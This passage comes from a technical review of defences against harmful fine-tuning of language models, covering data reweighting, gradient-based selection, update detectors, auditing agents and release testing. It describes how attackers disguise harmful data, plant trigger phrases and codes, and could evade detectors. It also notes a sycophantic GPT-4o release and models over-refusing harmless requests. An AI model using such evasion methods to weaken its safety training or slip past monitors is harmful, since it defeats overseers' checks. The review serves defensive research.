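Here σ<sub>i</sub> is the example's weight in training and *c* is a step size. An example gains weight if its loss is below the weighted average and loses weight if it is above. Suppose a benign and a harmful example start with equal weights and have losses of 1 and 3. The weighted average is 2, so with *c* = 1 the benign score rises by 0.5 and the harmful score falls by 0.5. Harmful examples tend to have higher losses because the model is learning to refuse at the same time. BDS also adds random noise to each update, so that it samples likely weights instead of finding a single best estimate.

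Hu and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B with 1,000 examples, mostly film-review sentences. They compared it with a filter that used a language model to classify each example as harmful or harmless, and with SAFT, which flags examples with unusual internal representations.

| Method | Harmful score, *p* = 0.1 | Harmful score, *p* = 0.3 | Task accuracy, *p* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model as filter | 35.2% | 40.5% | 89.7% |
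| SAFT | 27.6% | 29.6% | 90.9% |
| Booster | 8.3% | 40.6% | 92.1% |
| Alignment data without example weights | – | 11.2% | 93.7% |
| BDS | 1.2% | 1.2% | 93.3% |
| BDS without alignment data | 77.9% | 78.1% | 93.8% |

The language-model filter did no better than ordinary fine-tuning, which had a harmful score of 33.7% at *p* = 0.1. Much of BDS's advantage over the filters seems to come from the alignment data, since mixing it in without weighting the examples lowered the score to 11.2%. Adding the weights removed most of the remaining harm. Without alignment data, BDS had no information about which examples were unsafe, and the model probably had no other safety training.

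BDS does not need a benign majority, because it uses the alignment data as the standard for weighting examples. Its harmful score was 1.5% when 90% of the examples were harmful. With only harmful examples it was 1.8%, but Hu and colleagues used 5,000 alignment examples for that run instead of 1,000, to make the results more stable. The weights always add up to 1, as in Antibody, so BDS cannot lower the weight of every example at once, and training on the alignment data must counteract the harmful influence that remains.

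The protection also held on AlpacaEval's general instructions, where the harmful score was 2.3%, compared with 36.7% for Booster. But on XSTest, the model fully refused 21.2% of harmless requests and partly refused another 2.4%. Hu and colleagues attribute these refusals to the base model's limited understanding of language, but Ruellan and Benavides-Prado saw similar rates after training on stored refusals, so the alignment data may also be a cause.

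A pass over the data took 2.04 minutes with BDS and 2.01 without it. But the film-review runs used 20 passes and the AlpacaEval run used 100, and a live stream does not allow repeated passes. Another version replaces the separate scores with a 125-million-parameter network that reads an example and predicts its score. After training on film reviews, the network scored unseen news articles, and the model fine-tuned with those scores had a harmful score of 2.8%. The harmful examples apparently came from the same collection both times, so this mainly tests how the network handles new benign tasks, not new kinds of harm.

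### Dropping examples with large gradients

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, asked which benign examples do the most damage to a model's safety. They measured how strongly each one pulls on the weights:

$$G_i = \|\nabla_\theta\, \ell(x_i, y_i;\, \theta)\|$$

Fine-tuning on the 20% of a benign dataset with the largest gradients damaged safety more than fine-tuning on a random 20%. The 20% closest to the median did less damage than either.

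Their method applies this to each batch during training. It first discards examples whose loss is more than one standard deviation from the batch average, which leaves about 68%. It then computes *G*<sub>i</sub> for the rest and trains on those closest to the median, up to 20% of the original batch, or about six examples from a batch of 32.

Bach and colleagues trained three models on general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension, in that order. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over the four stages and three runs. O-LoRA keeps the updates for different tasks at right angles to each other.

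| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random selection | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| KL penalty | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| O-LoRA | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Gradient-based selection | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, average task accuracy was 1.8 points higher for Qwen2.5, 3.9 points higher for Qwen3 and about the same for Llama. However, the results depended heavily on the order of the tasks. In two other orders, Llama's attack rate with gradient-based selection was only about 1%. Choosing the smallest gradients instead of the middle ones made all three models even safer but lowered task accuracy by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

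Bach and colleagues also tried clipping, which limits the size of the gradient without dropping any examples. Clipping reduced Qwen2.5's attack rate only to 31.2%, so they conclude that the choice of examples matters more than the size of the updates. The result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because they trained with AdamW, which rescales gradients anyway.

The method does not detect harm itself, and benign examples with short answers can also produce large gradients. In a check of 10,000 benign examples, answers averaged 11.5 tokens in the group with the largest gradients, compared with 54.6 in the middle group. Many of the large-gradient examples were classification tasks or questions with short factual answers. The models had learned to write at length, so training on a one-word answer produced a large gradient. A model trained with this method might therefore be slow to learn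 that a user prefers short answers.

Nobody in these experiments uploaded harmful data on purpose. A safety-trained model assigns low probability to answers that comply with harmful requests, so harmful examples might have large gradients, and a filter that compares each example with the batch median might remove them. But if most of a batch is harmful, the median example is harmful too, and the other harmful examples would not stand out from it. The gradients of harmful examples would also shrink as the model became more likely to comply.

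### What each method needs

| Method | Data it must see together | Trusted safety data | Passes over user data | Use on a stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation filter | One item | Only to build the filter | None | Yes |
| Seal | Whole dataset | Yes | Several | No, scheduled batches only |
| BDS, separate scores | Whole dataset | Yes | 20 or more | No, scheduled batches only |
| BDS, scoring network | A dataset to train the network, then a batch | Yes | Several to train the network, one to score new items | Scoring only |
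| Gradient-based selection | One batch | No | One | Yes, in batches |

Only the moderation filter can screen a single example on its own. The scoring network could score one, but it weights each example relative to the others in a group, so a lone example would receive all the weight. Gradient-based selection has the same problem because it compares each example with the group's median, and a lone example is its own median. A company could use earlier traffic to set a fixed cutoff for either method, though none of the experiments tested this.

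Gradient-based selection is the best fit for frequent shared updates because they supply large batches. It made training about 50% slower, but a delay matters less in a scheduled update than when a user is waiting. Seal and the version of BDS with separate scores require the company to stop adding data before they start, which is possible for a nightly or monthly release. All these tests used supervised fine-tuning, so the developers of a system like Composer would first have to adapt the methods to rewards.

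### Damage that no single item reveals

An attacker who knows that a filter exists can make harmful training data look harmless. The survey by Huang and colleagues describes several attacks of this kind, and *TRACE* found that disguised wording still makes current filters less accurate. Methods that use losses or gradients do not depend on wording in the same way, but an attacker could try to evade them too.

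Other damage comes from data that contains no harmful text, such as ordinary instruction data, the attackers' votes in *LLM Hypnosis* and the sincere votes on GPT-4o. For a vote, the conversation to be filtered consists of a normal request, an answer the model wrote and a thumbs-up.

The effects of individual items also add up. If *g*<sub>h</sub> is the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and *g*<sub>i</sub> is the gradient of item *i*, a series of small training steps changes the harmful loss by roughly

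$$\Delta h \approx -\eta \sum_i g_i \cdot g_h$$

Screening items one at a time can miss harm that is spread across many of them. If each of 10,000 items lowered the harmful loss by 0.0001, together they would lower it by 1.0, which was enough to end refusals in the toy example for Booster. Removing any one item would make almost no difference, and a threshold strict enough to catch them all would leave little to train on. Grouping items by account or subject could expose a coordinated attack, but not a slight bias shared by most users.

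Screening alone can remove most openly harmful examples, and it is the easiest way to protect a temporary update because the service can skip the training. For updates that the company keeps, screening can slow the loss of safety but cannot limit the total loss, because items that each pass screening could together train the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

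## Testing updated weights before users receive them

A provider can also check the updated weights instead of the training data, and go back to the old weights if the check fails. This can catch damage that no single training item would have revealed.

### The perplexity-shift detector

Antonelli and colleagues propose a check for test-time training that never looks at the user's data. It relies on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a question *q* and an answer *t* of *n* tokens, the perplexity is

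$$\mathrm{PPL}_\theta(t \mid q) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log P(t_j \mid q, t_{<j};\ \theta)\right)$$

A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. Training that weakens refusals makes harmful answers more likely, so their perplexity falls.

The provider keeps a private set of harmful requests and answers, 100 pairs in the experiments. For each pair *i*, it measures how far the update from θ to θ′ lowered the perplexity, then summarizes the changes as Cohen's *d*, their mean divided by their standard deviation:

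$$D_i = \mathrm{PPL}_\theta(t_i \mid q_i) - \mathrm{PPL}_{\theta'}(t_i \mid q_i), \qquad d = \frac{\bar D}{s_D}$$

The provider flags the update if *d* is above a threshold set for that model. Suppose the provider had only three pairs and an update lowered their perplexities by 20, 8 and 14. The mean is 14 and the standard deviation is 6, so *d* is 14/6, or about 2.3. A harmless update might lower two of the perplexities by 2 and 4 and raise the other by 3, which gives a *d* of about 0.3. With Llama 3 8B's threshold of 0.56, the provider would flag the first update and accept the second.

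Antonelli and colleagues tested the detector on Qwen2.5 1.5B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 7B. The harmful updates came from two collections of harmful requests, and the benign ones came from general instructions and mathematics problems. They used half of the updates to set each threshold, which fell between 0.56 and 0.91, and the other half to test it. The detector caught every harmful update and flagged at most 2% of the benign ones.

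Each model's test had 49 harmful updates and 50 benign ones, so a false alarm rate of 2% means one false alarm. Even with no misses among 49, the true miss rate for one model could be as high as 6%. The private set came from JailbreakBench, which takes some of its requests from AdvBench. AdvBench was also one of the two sources of attacks, and this overlap may have made detection easier. But the detector also caught every update from the other source, a separate collection about weapons and drugs.

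All the updates in the test used few-example training with five LoRA steps. Prompt-only training, which uses no answers and weakens refusals less, would probably leave a weaker signal.

Damage confined to one subject could also escape notice, because *d* depends on how consistent the change is across pairs. If an update lowered the perplexity of ten pairs in 100 by the same amount and left the others unchanged, *d* would be about 0.33, below all four thresholds, however large the drop. A provider could calculate *d* separately for each kind of harm, but it would need more pairs and new thresholds. In the few-example attacks, training on one category usually unlocked the others too, so this weakness may matter more for slow changes in a shared model.

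### Cost and attackers who adapt

The check takes two extra forward passes, one with the old weights and one with the new, over the harmful pairs and 100 harmless mathematics questions. The flagging rule uses only the harmful pairs. For a temporary update, the old weights never change, so the provider can store their scores and run only the pass with the new weights for each request.

If each pair has 40 tokens, that pass covers 4,000 tokens. Five training steps on five examples of the same length cover 1,000 tokens, and training takes about three times as much computation per token as a forward pass. The check would therefore take somewhat more computation than the training it checks. For training on a long document, the added computation would be minor.

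As with input filters, false alarms do little harm if the service responds to them by answering with the original weights. It can therefore discard any flagged update, but a flag is a poor reason to close someone's account, because most flagged updates will be harmless when harmful ones are rare.

Antonelli and colleagues caution that the detector would probably not withstand attackers who adapt to it. An attacker might learn or guess the private pairs, or add a training penalty that limits the shift the detector measures. A user who can only supply text cannot directly add such a penalty, because the provider chooses the training objective. This makes the detector more promising for an ordinary product than for a service that lets customers write their own training code.

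### Comparing an update with known examples

A provider can also inspect the weights without running the model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, first trained copies of a model for three purposes: to comply with harmful requests, to refuse them, and to do ordinary tasks. They averaged the weight changes from the harmful training into one reference, μ<sub>C</sub>, and those from the other two kinds into another, μ<sub>N</sub>. They then describe an unknown update Δ*W* as a mixture of the two:

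$$\Delta W \approx \gamma_C\,\mu_C + \gamma_N\,\mu_N, \qquad s = \frac{\gamma_C}{\gamma_C + \gamma_N}$$

An update with γ<sub>C</sub> = 0.3 and γ<sub>N</sub> = 0.9 has a score of 0.25. Across 760 trained models, the score rose almost perfectly in step with the harmful ratio, though it is a different quantity. When two models trained on the same harmful requests, one with compliant answers and the other with refusals, the compliant one scored higher about 99% of the time. An update with a harmful ratio of 5% scored higher than a benign one 99.5% of the time.

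This approach looks well suited to personal updates. All the adapters start from the same base model, so the provider can build the references once and reuse them for every user. Building them can take as few as four to eight training runs of each kind.

The score is less suited to shared updates because it follows the proportion of harmful examples much more closely than their number, and it became noisier at the lowest proportions. The attacks that Souly and colleagues tested depended mainly on the number, so such an attack could succeed at a proportion too low to show up in the score. Bao and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, on models of up to 32 billion parameters.

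The original score failed to detect hidden triggers, ranking models that had one below benign models more often than above them. After Bao and colleagues added a reference built from similar triggers, the score ranked them correctly 72% of the time, but a provider would need examples of an attack to build such a reference.

### Behavior that a standard test does not reach

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) found in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* that the most obvious test, asking the new model harmful questions and counting its refusals, often fails against deliberate attacks. They gave an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 tools for investigating a fine-tuned model and had it score the model's risk from 0 to 10. The agent ran 20 times on each of five benign fine-tuned models and eight attacks whose individual training examples looked harmless.

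| What the agent could use | Attacks detected, with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|
| Its own questions to the old and new models | 1.4% |
| A fixed test of 330 harmful requests | 19.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% |
| All three | 35.6% |
| Data, own questions, and a test adapted to the suspected attack | 47.7% |
| The above, plus summaries of all the data and the ability to run code | 56.2% |

Some of the models misbehaved only when a request contained a trigger phrase or used a code they had learned from the training data. The agent could find the phrase or code in that data and use it to test the model. A company that checked only the new weights' answers to standard questions would have no reason to try that phrase or code.

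The 1% false-alarm rate amounts to one of 100 benign audits, so the exact figures are uncertain. Some false alarms were partly justified, because benign training had weakened the model's refusals. With access to the data and both models, another agent that reviewed ten separate audits detected 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit. A newer model than Sonnet 4 would probably do better.

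Triggers are less of a problem for temporary updates because the altered weights are used for only one request, and the service can check the answer with an ordinary moderation filter before sending it. An audit that includes the data is most useful for a shared model, whose weights will be used for millions of requests that nobody has seen yet. But each of the agent's datasets came from one customer, and finding one group's trigger among millions of conversations would be much harder.

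### Certified regions

Every test so far samples a model's behavior after an update. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, instead prove in advance that no update within certain limits can break a chosen property. They look for a region *T* around the current weights in which

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(\theta', x, y)\big] \le \delta \quad \text{for every } \theta' \in T$$

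Here φ measures failure, such as the error rate on a task, and δ is the highest acceptable average. The region is a box that gives each weight a lower and an upper limit. If a weight's limits are 0.45 and 0.58 and training moves it to 0.70, the method sets it back to 0.58. Doing this for every weight keeps the model in the region, regardless of the data or training method.

To certify a box, the method computes the range of values that each layer could produce with any weights in the box. Suppose the score for the correct answer on one test image must lie between 2.1 and 2.9, and every other score between 1.0 and 1.8. The model then classifies this image correctly with any weights in the box. Repeating this for all the test examples gives a minimum accuracy. An optimizer widens the box to leave room for learning, while a penalty keeps the minimum accuracy above the required level.

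The proof also has to allow for the limited number of test examples. If φ lies between 0 and 1, then with *N* independent examples and a permitted chance β of being wrong, the worst average failure rate calculated for the box must satisfy

$$\hat\phi \le \delta - \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

With 1,000 examples and β = 0.05, the margin is about 3.9 percentage points. To certify a failure rate of at most 10%, the provider would need a calculated worst case of at most 6.1%.

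The limit suits a model that never stops training because every update has to stay in the same box, so small losses cannot add up past δ. However, the guarantee covers only requests like those in the test and would not extend to new languages or new kinds of misuse.

### The distance to a large chatbot

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified accuracy on earlier tasks, but only for sets of weights far smaller than a chatbot's. They trained an image network with two small convolutional layers and a final layer to recognize handwritten digits. They also used ResNet18, a standard image model, but after the first task they updated only the classifier on top of it. For text, they trained a single linear layer to recognize hate speech or judge whether a review was positive, using the outputs of large language models whose own weights stayed fixed.

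A ten-class final layer for ResNet18 has about 5,000 weights. An 8-billion-parameter chatbot has more than a million times as many, and the largest commercial models are bigger. Refusal is also harder to specify than a correct label, because it depends on a series of generated tokens.

Deep networks are also an obstacle because the calculation treats values in a layer as if they varied independently, even when they depend on the same earlier weights. If two neurons copy one value that lies between 0.9 and 1.16, their difference is always zero, but the calculated range runs from −0.26 to 0.26. These errors grow from layer to layer, so the certified limits on the early layers of a deep network may be so tight that those layers can barely change.

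Keeping weights inside a box can prevent learning even in a small network. In one digit experiment, accuracy on the second task was only 20% with the standard method, but 73% when the researchers used a sample of that task's data in advance to decide which weights most needed room to change. A provider can't sample future conversations, but recent ones might be a fair substitute.

Training on two digit tasks took 43 seconds with certification and 16 without, so computation was not the main problem at this scale. The first practical use in a chat service may be to certify a small safety classifier that reads a frozen model's outputs. The company could then keep updating the classifier without making it miss more harm than the limit allows. The chatbot itself would still need ordinary tests.

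### Slow decline between releases

For a shared update, the company runs those tests before each release and has to decide which model to compare the new version with. If it always uses the previous version, small losses can add up unnoticed. For example, if the refusal rate may drop by at most 2 percentage points per release, ten releases that each lose 1 point would all pass, and the rate would fall from 95% to 85%. If the company instead compared each release with the original model, the third would fail because its refusal rate would be 3 points below the original.

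Medical researchers know this problem as bio-creep. A new drug may be approved because it is not much worse than an existing one, and the next may be approved because it is not much worse than that one. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied the same risk for diagnostic software that keeps learning after approval. They compared a policy that tests each update against the first approved version with one that tests it against the current version.

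Comparing each release with a fixed original stops the decline but does not protect improvements. If the fifth version refused 98% of harmful requests, the sixth could fall to 93% and still be within 2 points of the original. Comparing the sixth version with the fifth would catch that drop. A company can require each release to pass both tests, and SafeAnchor's monitoring includes the comparison with the original.

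Feng and colleagues also require an update to be better in at least one respect and not much worse in any other. This rule blocks updates that improve nothing, but if each update is compared only with the current version, a company could repeatedly trade a little safety for a little usefulness.

Frequent testing also gives bad versions more chances to pass by luck. At one release every five hours, a company makes about 34 releases a week. If every version were bad and each had a 5% chance of passing, one or two would get through weekly. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, models regularly got worse over time under simple policies that did not control errors over the whole series of tests. Policies that did control them reduced the decline without blocking many more good updates. These simulations assumed a constant population of patients, whereas a chatbot's users and their requests change.

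Much stricter testing takes only about three times as many test requests. Suppose the company wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a model whose refusal rate has fallen from 95% to 93%, and at least an 80% chance of accepting one that has not changed. It needs about 900 test requests. If it releases a new version every five hours, it makes 1,752 releases a year. Lowering the 5% limit to 1 in 1,752 would let through about one bad version a year even if every version were bad, and would take about 2,600 requests.

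The company should keep the reference model as well as its score. Test requests become outdated, and a company that uses the same ones for years may select versions that happen to do well on them. If it has kept the reference model, it can run both that model and the updated one on new requests and have the same judge score their answers. If its policies change, it can adopt a new reference after a full safety review. Each new reference allows another 2-point loss, but one review a year limits the loss to 2 points a year instead of 2 points every five hours.

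### Choosing what blocks a release and where to return

A fixed reference helps only with behavior that the company measures. For example, Cursor's published account of Composer's release checks doesn't mention any safety tests. When OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, it already had tests for hallucination and deception, but it used them mainly to track progress rather than to block a launch. It also had experts spend a lot of time talking with each new model. That was feasible for the five major updates it had made to GPT-4o in about a year, but it would not be feasible for 34 updates a week.

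A company that updates its model frequently could run automatic tests on every version and have experts examine one version a week. If a problem was found later, the company could safely return to the latest version that passed expert review. If it was found the day before the next review, the company would lose about six days of learning.

The company could lose less by saving the versions in between. If a fault persists once it appears, the company can test the middle version, discard the half that cannot contain the first bad version, and repeat. Finding the first bad version among 34 takes at most six tests. The company needs a test for the fault, which it may have to write first.

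A model with a trillion weights takes about 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight, so saving every version for a year would take about 3.5 petabytes. Keeping every version from the past month and one from each earlier month would take less than a tenth of that. The company would also have to record which data went into each version, so that when it resumed training it could leave out the feedback that caused the fault.

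Rollback is easier for personal updates because removing an adapter restores the original model immediately. But the user then loses everything the assistant had learned, so a service might keep several earlier adapters for each person. The perplexity-shift detector could help choose among them if the service compared each adapter with the original model rather than with the previous night's adapter. The detector's thresholds came from five-step updates, so the service would need new ones for adapters trained for months.
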